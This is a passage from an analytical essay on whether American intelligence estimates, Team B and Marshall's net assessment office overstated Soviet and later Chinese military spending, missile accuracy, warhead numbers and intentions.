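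Part of the error came from treating Soviet industry as if it were American. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), which draws on the historian Lawrence Freedman, traces predictions of 500 new Soviet missiles a year to extrapolations from American economic capacity. The bomber gap had just given estimators reason to doubt that Soviet factories could keep up such a pace, but they did not question their assumptions.

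The agencies also disagreed. In 1958 and 1959 Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long time. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the missile had technical problems, while Air Force intelligence thought it had none and was already being deployed rapidly. The CIA, Army and Navy analysts were right. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had put only a handful of the bulky early missiles into service and were waiting for a better one. As late as June 1961, Air Force intelligence was forecasting up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. Army and Navy intelligence had given much lower figures throughout. Since the agencies generally shared their information, their estimates differed mostly because they made different assumptions.

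Garthoff also blames the insurance argument, since estimators leaned towards the worst case because they thought it more prudent.

### The missiles that the agencies missed

The agencies missed most of the missiles that the Soviet Union was building to hit targets in Europe and Asia, even as they forecast hundreds of ICBMs that did not exist. American estimators thought mainly about a nuclear exchange between the two homelands and called everything else peripheral. Soviet planners had American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders and did not consider those forces peripheral. As late as 1963, the estimators admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union gave such priority to missiles aimed at Europe and Asia.

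One mistake led Americans both to expect heavy bombers that never appeared and to fail to foresee the medium bombers that the Soviets built. They exaggerated the threat to themselves and underrated the threat to their allies, so it would be misleading to say that they simply overstated Soviet power.

The low ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 came from another American assumption, that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and that several hundred would do. In 1964 the agencies wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe it would try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four more years. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also cared mainly about deterrence and had already decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The forecasts rose slightly each year but stayed too low. Even Air Force intelligence,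 usually the most alarmed, expected only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970.

These forecasts count against the claim that Washington always exaggerated, but they also made later exaggeration more likely. Officials had read for years that the Soviet Union would stop at a few hundred missiles, then watched it pass a thousand and keep going. Some concluded that the estimators had misread Soviet aims as well as Soviet numbers. In 1975 the Soviet Union began to field missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. Alarm then centred on a "window of vulnerability", which Garthoff calls the second missile gap. This was a period in the early 1980s when a surprise attack might destroy most American land-based missiles.

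The Soviet build-up would have looked less strange if compared with the American one. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. The United States then stopped adding launchers and put more warheads on the ones it had. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

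### Wohlstetter's choice of years

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had made his name at RAND, disputed the popular belief that American officials drove the arms race by exaggerating Soviet power. He compared forecasts that secretaries of defence had given since the early 1960s with the forces that the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most of them were too low.

Wohlstetter had a good case for the years he covered, but his result depended on those years. His series begins in the early 1960s, just as the agencies were giving up the idea of a missile gap, and covers much the same period that Garthoff singles out as the exception. If it began in 1955, it would open with two enormous overestimates.

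An article in The New York Review of Books answered Wohlstetter by looking at a longer period of twenty years. It argued that officials had usually overestimated the danger over that period, and that the Soviet threat had very rarely exceeded their "worst case". The first claim is right, but the second is too strong. In 1964, the highest official forecast for mid-1970 was the Air Force's 900, and the Soviet Union exceeded it by more than half.

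### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House, believed that the official estimates understated the Soviet build-up. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) recounts how the board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford in August 1975 to arrange a "competitive analysis", in which outside experts would study the same secret evidence as the agencies and see whether it supported other conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first review an estimate that was already under way. The board found it weak and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

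Bush and the board set up three panels, one on missile accuracy, one on air defence and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran of Cold War policy, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms-control official. The panel had twelve weeks at most.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) opens by acknowledging that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Pipes and his colleagues mainly accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging, because the estimators thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too. They also argued that the estimators trusted data from satellites and other instruments but neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet doctrine, history and speeches. Team B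 concluded from that evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were building the forces to do it. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983, and that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

They supported this with ten short papers on particular weapons and programmes. One concerned the Backfire, a new bomber that the CIA thought the Soviet Union had built to attack targets in Europe and Asia. Team B expected perhaps 500 of them by early 1984. It argued that this many Backfires, together with the Fencer, another new Soviet strike aircraft, would be more than the nearby targets required, which suggested that some were for use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires by 1984, so this argument about Soviet intentions lost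 its main premise.

Another paper dealt with civil defence. Soviet planners hoped to keep casualties in a nuclear war under 10 million, and Team B thought they would reach an acceptable level if current efforts continued. CIA analysts later calculated that full use of shelters and the evacuation of cities would still leave 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million dead. With little preparation, there would be about 120 million.

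The team also exaggerated the Backfire's range and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. It expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded. It worried that Soviet crews could quickly turn medium-range missiles into ICBMs, which they never did. It also worried that Soviet scientists might have found a new way to detect submarines, though nobody had evidence of one. Counting the two papers above, the team made at least seven specific errors, all of which overstated the threat.

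Such a run of errors is less suspicious because the errors were related. The same few people made them in the same twelve weeks. The panel's instructions were to find out whether Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies believed, so it was unlikely to spend its time on Soviet programmes that the agencies had overrated.

Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, which is a slight overstatement. Team B was right, as Garthoff himself says, that the agencies had underestimated the ICBM build-up of the 1960s and that estimators had read American ideas into Soviet planning. But Team B's history of the estimates covers 1962 to 1975, so, like Wohlstetter's, it begins too late to include the missile gap.

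In its February 1978 report, the Senate committee approved of outside reviews but thought the Team B review had gone badly. It said the organisers had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives by choosing people from one end of the political spectrum of opinion, and that the agencies had sent fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Somebody had also leaked the results, and the committee rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

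Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart thought the exercise was little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a review meant to explain why earlier estimates had been too low naturally needed people who thought so. He pointed out that a similar review in 1962 might have called on people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good defence of choosing critics, but not of treating their report as a balanced estimate. Malcolm Wallop complained that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was right, but he was defending Team B, and later evidence has mostly contradicted its findings.

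The team still has defenders. Stephen Rosen, Marshall's former assistant, accepted at a CIA conference in 2001 that some of its projections were wrong, but argued that it had raised the level of debate by forcing analysts to see that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear weapons and considered superiority worth a lot of money. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, reprinted parts of the team's report with an introduction that credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks the team had little direct effect on the estimates, beyond making the CIA more cautious about Soviet objectives and encouraging the military agencies in their dissents.

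### How accurate were the missiles?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged the technical panels much more favourably, finding that they had made a constructive contribution. Three decades later, evidence from Soviet archives cast doubt on the accuracy panel's work. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet defence official, to compare American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet ones.

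Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies thought that the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads had a CEP of about 470 metres at best. The accuracy panel thought the missiles were more accurate, and after 1976 the agencies generally used about 400 metres. Kataev's papers give a CEP of 650 to 700 metres for these missiles, so the agencies' revision had made their estimate worse. When the Soviet Union began testing improved versions in October 1977, the agencies estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated it at 350 to 400 metres.

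A hundred metres or so matters a great deal when the target is a missile in a concrete silo. If a warhead has to land within a distance R of the silo to destroy it, the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

Suppose that R is 300 metres, that every missile works, and that the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying its silo, and about 140 silos survive both. With a CEP of 400 metres and the same number of missiles and warheads, the chance falls to 32 percent and about 460 silos survive.

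In 1981 the agencies reported that a well-executed Soviet attack of this kind could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of its targets, and would reach about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig recalculated the results from the Soviet figures and found that the Soviet Union barely reached the reported capability in 1991. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and first deployed them in 1988.

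The agencies also overestimated how well Soviet silos could withstand an attack. In 1978 they projected that in ten years about 670 Soviet silos would survive an American first strike, while about 17 American silos would survive a Soviet one. The comparison was alarming, but both figures were wrong. It also left out American submarines and bombers, which could have devastated the Soviet Union on their own.

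Garthoff, writing before Podvig's study, thought that the agencies had underrated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. Kataev's figures suggest that they were already overrating it then. Garthoff also attributes the later overestimates to the Soviet tests of 1977 and 1978 rather than to Team B, while Podvig holds the accuracy panel partly responsible. The agencies eventually began to correct the accuracy figures, by early 1984, and their next estimate put the danger to American silos ten years later than before.

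### What the Soviet Union spent

Team B had a stronger case on Soviet military spending. The agencies kept to their low estimate of the Soviet defence burden until 1975, when a source who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 gave a figure twice the American estimate for that year. This and other evidence convinced the agencies that their estimates had been too low by about the same factor for ten or twelve years. Marshall had been right to doubt the CIA's figures. Garthoff thinks that even the CIA's later, higher estimates were probably too low. Soviet planners set prices arbitrarily, so even Soviet leaders did not know the true burden.

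Team B took the doubling as proof that the armed forces had an almost absolute first claim on Soviet resources, whereas Marshall had read the same burden as a sign of strain. Team B wrote that competition from the civilian economy had not yet held back Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. But the agencies had been counting the existing missiles and bombers fairly accurately for years, so the new figures mainly raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces, not their estimated size.

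Later events favour Marshall. Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending when Team B wrote. The agencies missed this for years and kept estimating annual growth of 4 to 5 percent. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 percent a year, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983. Over seven years, annual growth of 4.5 percent would raise a budget by 36 percent, while annual growth of 2 percent would raise it by 15 percent.

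The CIA had thus underestimated how much the Soviet Union spent and later overestimated how fast that spending was growing, which made the build-up look relentless. Even so, James Noren, a retired CIA economist who had worked on the Soviet economy, believed that Americans would have been more alarmed about Soviet programmes without the estimates, and would have spent much more on defence. Haines and Leggett summarise his view in *Watching the Bear*. Noren is hardly neutral, but the public's guesses would plausibly have been less accurate than the CIA's flawed estimates.

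### What Soviet officials said afterwards

As the Cold War ended, American researchers could ask Soviet officials what they had been trying to do. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former officers, military analysts and weapons-industry managers for a study that Marshall sponsored and BDM finished in 1995. After the study's release, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

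BDM's researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly American nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. A Soviet general described a 1972 exercise at which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million people. When his staff asked him to push a button as part of the exercise, Brezhnev trembled and asked whether it was really only an exercise. A 1968 study by the Soviet defence ministry had found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

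The interviews partly support Team B on superiority. The Soviet Union did want to have more ICBMs than the United States, though the officials explained this as fear of falling behind. They also said the arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and some that the forces did not want. When somebody proposed cutting missiles, industry officials objected that people would lose their jobs. An American who saw only the missiles could easily have mistaken the buildup for a plan to win a war.

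BDM also found one important underestimate. American officials had come to doubt that the Soviet Union would strike first if it believed an American attack was imminent, but Soviet commanders had kept that option open for many years. In a crisis, this error might have been more dangerous than any of the overestimates.

Former officials can forget things, and they have reasons to remember their own intentions as defensive. Podvig's documents include test results from the 1970s, which don't depend on memory and which fit the officials' account. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union probably never tried to acquire a first-strike capability. The two sources overlap a little, since BDM interviewed Kataev.

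Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the BDM report and doubted its account of the arms industry's power. His doubt is slightly surprising, because he had argued since 1963 that bureaucratic interests shaped Soviet forces. Still, he had sponsored interviews that could have embarrassed the hawks, and to some extent did, though by 1995 the Soviet Union was gone and the findings no longer threatened anyone's policy.

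### Who made the errors

Very few of these errors belong to the Office of Net Assessment. The bomber and missile gaps were over by 1961, twelve years before the office existed, and the agencies' low forecasts of the 1960s also came before it. Most of the later errors appeared in National Intelligence Estimates. The agencies were also slow to notice that the rivalry was ending, a mistake one might have expected from people who planned for endless competition. In December 1988 they wrote that they had not yet detected clear signs of new Soviet security ideas. Less than a week later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

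Critics often cite Team B against net assessment, but its members wrote that they had attempted nothing "like a net assessment". They discussed American forces only to put certain Soviet programmes in perspective. Marshall's connection with Team B was limited, and its report thanks him as one of six experts who briefed the members. Another was Sherman Kent, who had run the CIA's estimates for many years. Team B was attacking his successors, so the fact that an expert briefed it doesn't show that he agreed with its conclusions.

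The people most alarmed about the Soviet Union often objected to comparisons between it and the United States. Team B complained that the official estimates contained unacknowledged net assessments that played down the threat. A larger dispute followed in 1979 and 1980, when Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, tried to show in the estimates what Soviet forces could actually accomplish against American ones. According to Garthoff, this made Soviet forces look less capable. The military intelligence chiefs objected that only the Defense Department should compare American forces with Soviet ones, and the 1980 estimate went out with two rival sets of main conclusions. Under a settlement in the early 1980s, the CIA worked more closely with the Pentagon's net assessment office and left such comparisons out of its estimates.

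The critics' charge therefore holds up quite well against American intelligence forecasts, at least for the Soviet forces that could reach the United States and for Soviet intentions in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It fails for the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 and for the weapons aimed at Europe around 1960. Against Marshall's office it remains mostly unproven. The office relied on CIA figures for at least some of its work, and even a careful comparison of American forces with an inflated Soviet projection would have overstated Soviet power. Marshall caught one such error, in the estimate of the Soviet defence burden. The assessments that would show whether his staff caught the others, such as the missile accuracies or the predicted bombers that never appeared, are still secret.

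## Have American estimates overstated Chinese military power?

Historians can compare forecasts of Soviet forces with what the Soviet Union eventually built. Most claims about China's build-up cannot yet be settled, because it is still under way and the Chinese government discloses little. However, a few old forecasts have reached their target dates, and some analysts have published enough of their work for anyone to repeat their calculations.

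### How $232 billion becomes $711 billion

China announced a defence budget of 1.67 trillion yuan for 2024, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. Hardly anyone outside China thinks that this covers everything. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan put the true figure at "probably close to about $700 billion". Mackenzie Eaglen, in *China’s Hidden Military Spending*, reached $711 billion for 2022, using research by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*, called figures of this size exaggerated and estimated $471 billion for 2024. (Taylor Fravel directs the MIT programme that Posen used to run.)

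Both calculations start from the official budget and adjust it twice. The analysts add military spending that the budget leaves out, such as the cost of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They also convert yuan into dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that reflects what money buys in each country. Food and housing cost less in China, so the market rate understates what China gets for the money it spends on them for its soldiers.

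The choice of rate matters a lot, because the dollar value is the number of yuan divided by the rate. At the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, 100 billion yuan is worth $14 billion. At 4.2, the World Bank's PPP rate for the whole Chinese economy, it is worth $24 billion. At 1.2, the rate the economist Peter Robertson calculated for military labour in 2019, it is worth $83 billion. At 9.3, the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment, it is worth $11 billion.

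| | Fravel and colleagues, for 2024 | Eaglen, for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the market rate | $232 billion | $229 billion |
| Official budget after PPP conversion | $321 billion | $549 billion |
| Spending outside the official budget | $150 billion | $162 billion |
| Estimated total | $471 billion | $711 billion |
| American spending used for comparison | $1,229–1,319 billion | $742 billion |
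| China as a share of the United States | 36–38 percent | 96 percent |

The two estimates differ by $240 billion, and $228 billion of that comes from the conversion. They hardly differ on hidden spending, although it gets most of the attention.

Eaglen splits China's official budget into $68 billion for personnel, $76 billion for training and maintenance, and $85 billion for equipment, using proportions that China reported to the United Nations. Eaglen then raises the training and equipment amounts by nearly 60 percent and multiplies the personnel budget by a wage factor, which Business Insider gives as 4.31, to get $293 billion for personnel.

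Fravel and colleagues object to this treatment of both soldiers and weapons. They note that a newly promoted American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and the Chinese equivalent about 7,300 yuan ($1,014). That is a ratio of about 2.7, well below 4.31. They also argue that China has no price advantage in advanced equipment, because it still imports engines, chips and machine tools and spends heavily to develop its own. Using the sergeants' ratio and the World Bank's equipment rate in Eaglen's calculation lowers personnel to about $183 billion, equipment to about $62 billion, and the total from $711 billion to about $528 billion.

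The equipment rate is also open to challenge. The World Bank surveys prices for civilian machinery, and prices for destroyers are not published. A warship built with Chinese labour and steel may well be cheaper than the rate implies. *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson 2023) put Chinese spending at 59 percent of the American defence budget. That is higher than the share Fravel and colleagues estimated but far below near-parity, even though advocates of the highest estimates have relied on Robertson's earlier work on wages.

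What is counted as American spending matters almost as much. Eaglen adds paramilitary police, pensions and the coast guard to China's total, then compares it with the Pentagon's budget alone. The United States pays for its veterans and its coast guard through other departments, and veterans alone cost $369 billion in 2024. Fravel and colleagues count these items on both sides. This is consistent, but it makes the United States look stronger than it is, because spending on veterans' health care doesn't buy military equipment. Without veterans, police and coast guards on either side, Fravel and colleagues' figures come to about $358 billion for China and $825 billion for the United States, which puts Chinese spending at 43 percent of American spending.

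According to Fravel and colleagues, a 2023 congressional bill on Chinese defence spending would have counted civilian technology with military uses for China but not for the United States. A double standard like this suggests threat inflation.

Eaglen concedes that PPP rates come from the general economy rather than the arms industry, but thinks researchers can still use them to estimate military spending accurately. Eaglen also argues that $711 billion may be too low, because nobody can price China's maritime militia or its state hackers. Eaglen's strongest point is that China can concentrate its forces near home while the United States spreads its own across three regions, which would be just as true if China spent $471 billion.

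Fravel and colleagues test the high estimates without relying on exchange rates. They note that China has fewer modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. This is some evidence against the high estimates, but it is limited because the United States built up its fleet over decades, and a rival that had only recently caught up in annual spending would still own less.

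The Pentagon's estimates are much lower than Eaglen's. Bertuca (2024) reported in *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* that the Pentagon gave that range in December 2024. According to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Pentagon said in 2025 that the true figure might be 32 to 63 percent above the official one, whereas in 2002 it had said the true figure might be four times the official one. Either the Pentagon has become more careful or China's reporting has improved, and CSIS thinks the official figures may be closer to the truth than they used to be. Either way, the charge of inflation applies much better to some think tanks and politicians than to the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon would spend any extra money.

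In December 2026 a Washington defence consultancy concluded that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Equipment made up 42.4 percent of the military spending China reported for 2024. The same share of the official 2026 budget would be about $117 billion, less than the Pentagon spends on weapons, so the finding probably depends a good deal on how yuan are converted to dollars and on spending outside the official budget.

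The Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* argues that the official budget is suspect partly because, at only 1.5 percent of the Chinese economy, it is implausibly low. But Japan spent 1.4 percent in 2025, according to CSIS, and China has spent about 2 percent or less for more than two decades. The Soviet Union's share was many times larger. By Marshall's reasoning of 1972, a low share is more worrying than a high one, because China could spend much more before straining its economy.

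### How many warheads?

Some American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been too high and others too low. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) review many of these forecasts in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. They work at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, and estimate that China now has about 620 warheads.

The most alarming well-known figure came from outside government. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear warheads. He and a team of students had been studying the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. Plutonium is a better guide to the number of warheads than tunnels, since a country may dig many tunnels to protect a few missiles. An independent panel of experts estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium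 available for weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues think that its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads. China has not made weapons plutonium in large quantities since the early 1990s, so it probably had no more plutonium in 2011, which would have left less than a kilogram for each of 3,000 warheads.

The table sets the main official forecasts against the Pentagon's later counts. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the Pentagon's intelligence service.

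| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, 1984 | More than 800 warheads by 1994 | Still in the low 200s in 2020 | Too high |
| DIA, 1999 | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s | Too high |
| Pentagon, 2020 | At least double the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022 | Too low |
| Pentagon, 2021 | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s in the report of December 2025 | Open |
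| Pentagon, 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Pentagon omitted this forecast from 2023 | Open |

In 2020 the Pentagon projected that China's nuclear arsenal would "at least" double over ten years, and it doubled in about two. The words "at least" kept the projection technically correct, but a planner who expected the doubling to take a decade would have underestimated the pace.

The DIA's 1999 forecast was more than twice the Pentagon's 2020 count of Chinese warheads, but China had more than 500 by 2023, so the forecast was roughly right about the number and about three years too early. An older overview from the Federation of American Scientists, written when the stockpile was around 200, called past American projections "highly inflated". That was correct at the time, but a reader who concluded that all such forecasts were inflated would have been badly surprised later, as Americans were when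 Soviet missile numbers passed a thousand.

The present estimates also may not be independent of each other. Kristensen and colleagues say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads from the forces they can observe, unless they assign up to 160 warheads to missile silos that China has recently built. With that allowance they arrive at about 620, so their figure agrees with the Pentagon's partly because they adjusted it to fit. They themselves warn that reports on China tend to build on one another until they form an echo chamber.

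The Pentagon's latest report, dated 23 December 2025 (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*), said that China had been producing warheads more slowly than in earlier years. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach that number from 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add nearly 100 a year, which is about its pace from 2022 to 2024. Kristensen and colleagues think that the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, but they consider the forecast feasible, provided that China fills its silos and, to go much beyond 1,000, makes more plutonium. The 2020 forecast may have gone wrong because it similarly extended the slow growth of earlier decades.

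China is building two reactors that could supply plutonium for warheads. By some estimates, they could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material a year, enough for over 100 warheads at the plutonium-per-warhead ratio implied by the present stock. The Pentagon says China intends to use civilian nuclear plants for this purpose. China says the reactors are for electricity only, and some experts think they would be a very inefficient way to make bombs. An analyst who already expects China to race to nuclear parity will count the reactors as part of it.

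Some officials go well beyond the Pentagon's numbers. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026), a hawkish commentary, quotes President Trump telling American generals in October 2025 that China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons in five years. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile. To match that stockpile by late 2030, China would have to add more than 500 warheads a year, over five times its fastest recent pace. Schneider also quotes an American general as saying that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States. That may be true, but nobody outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles, or how many warheads each missile would carry.

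The record does not show that American estimates have generally overstated Chinese military capability. By CSIS's figures, Chinese military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, and the Pentagon was slow to foresee the new warheads. The exaggerated claims are mainly those that put China close to equality with the United States, such as the $711 billion budget estimate and the prediction of nuclear parity by 2030. The Pentagon has also reported Chinese failures. Erickson notes that its latest report covers the removal of many senior officers and confirms that the first submarine of a new class sank at the pier.

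### Marshall's office and AirSea Battle

Desch complained that Marshall was preoccupied with China in the 1990s, while Marshall's defenders cite that preoccupation as foresight. Later events have supported his judgment about China's military capability. In 2000 China still spent less on its military than Japan did, but by 2025 it was spending more than the next 22 countries in the region combined. Marshall deserves some credit for choosing the right country, although his office was not counting only on China's rise, since it also studied whether China might collapse.

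The office's war games about Chinese missiles helped inspire AirSea Battle, a concept for fighting an enemy whose long-range weapons could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. The Air Force and Navy began developing it in 2009. In the version The Washington Post described in 2012, American bombers and submarines would destroy radars and missile launchers inside China before a larger air and naval assault. Pentagon officials denied that they had any single country in mind. In 2015 they dropped the name and made the work part of a broader concept.

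Critics had already complained that the games took a Chinese missile attack for granted. That assumption, made for an exercise, was influencing real plans once the services wrote a concept around the attack and began to consider which bombers and submarines they would need to respond to it.

Defenders can reply, correctly, that planners need some enemy to test their bases against and that the missiles turned out to be real. According to the Pentagon's latest report, China's DF-27 missile has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and can hit ships. The office was right to worry that carriers and runways were vulnerable, regardless of China's intentions.

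The proposed response is harder to defend. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, according to Kristensen and colleagues. If American bombers destroyed DF-26 launchers on the mainland to protect a carrier, Chinese commanders might conclude that the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear force. An American planner who thinks a Chinese attack very likely may accept that risk, but one who thinks it unlikely should prefer hardened shelters and dispersed aircraft, which threaten nobody. The choice therefore depended partly on a judgment about Chinese aims, which the games could not provide.

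### What China wants

Prominent Americans have stated China's aims with great confidence. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in Trump's second term, wrote in 2021 that if China subjugated Taiwan it could turn to the Philippines next. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for President Biden, wrote that China had long been trying to displace the United States as world leader. Michael Swaine objected to such claims in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022), a report for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. He mainly examined American descriptions of the threat and argued that they often went beyond the evidence.

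For a 2025 article in the journal International Security, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan used computer-assisted text analysis to study about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader. The newsletter Pekingnology published part of their article in *What Does China Want?*, a supportive post. Their Chinese sources included People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Qiushi, its policy magazine. They tracked three expressions, which translate as "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States".

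They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with keeping its regime stable than with expanding. They argued that its aims are limited to its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that most of these aims go back at least to the nineteenth century. The introduction to *What Does China Want?*, a Sinica Podcast interview with the three, is slightly more cautious, describing China as "primarily" a status quo power.

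The journal published four letters in reply, with an answer from Kang, Wong and Chan. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomed the challenge to conventional opinion but objected that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan had anticipated this objection, arguing that the party teaches these statements to schoolchildren, so it must at least want its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones answered that a government does not necessarily believe what it teaches.

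In another letter in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall criticised the word-counting method. Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will miss many of the attacks. They added that China has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown, even if its goals have stayed the same, and that the article largely overlooked China's clashes with its neighbours.

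Peaceful official rhetoric is weak evidence of peaceful intentions if an aggressive power would probably use it too. Suppose that a contented power would talk peacefully in this way 95 percent of the time, and that a power secretly bent on dominance would do so 80 percent of the time, because few governments announce such plans. A reader who starts at 50 percent and then reads all 12,000 articles should end up about 54 percent confident that the power is contented, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) is about 0.54. The number of articles makes little difference if one policy produced them all.

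The hawks' evidence has the same problem. The Pentagon says that China's navy is aiming for nine aircraft carriers by 2035. A country planning to dominate Asia would want carriers, but so would a rich trading nation with no such plan. Pekingnology fairly criticizes analysts who dismiss every peaceful Chinese statement as propaganda but accept every harsh one as sincere, since if official statements are worthless as evidence, that includes the harsh ones.

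The nuclear build-up is ambiguous in much the same way. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have sized their nuclear force according to whom they saw as the main adversary since the 1960s. On this reading, the build-up is better explained by that old policy, now applied to the United States, than by a sprint to parity. That would make it less ambitious than many in Washington believe, but no less hostile.

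The Pentagon's language about China has changed faster than its estimates of Chinese forces. Under Biden it called China a "pacing challenge". Its December 2025 report still described a massive nuclear expansion, but also said it was "logical" for China's military to grow with its economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*. The warhead count had barely changed since the Biden-era report. The tone probably changed more because of the new president than because of anything analysts had learned about China.

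The critics have the better case against anyone who presents a Chinese plan for world leadership as an established fact, because the public evidence doesn't establish it. But Kang, Wong and Chan haven't established the opposite either. China does, however, openly reserve the right to use force against Taiwan, and its military activity around the island reached a record level in 2025. Kang, Wong and Chan count Taiwan among China's limited and long-standing aims, but a war over it would still be a catastrophe. An American government could reasonably prepare for that war without believing that China wants to dominate the world.

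## Can a diagnosis be shown to be wrong?

Critics say that net assessment is full of claims that no event could contradict. For example, nine Chinese aircraft carriers would be consistent both with the view that China wants to dominate Asia and with the view that it doesn't. An assessment can go untested because it makes no forecast, because its forecast lacks a date or probability, because it stays secret, or because its author treats contrary evidence as further support. An office could fix the first three problems by changing its rules, but the fourth is an error of reasoning, which collecting more intelligence won't correct.

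### Missing forecasts, missing dates and secrecy

Marshall once wrote that the Soviet Union was making a "well-financed, steadily growing, increasingly effective" effort to catch up in military technology. Desch quotes the remark in The National Interest as an example of Marshall's gloom. Somebody could check "steadily growing" against Soviet budgets, but "increasingly effective" means little until the analyst says how to measure effectiveness and what level to expect by what year, details that many diagnoses omit.

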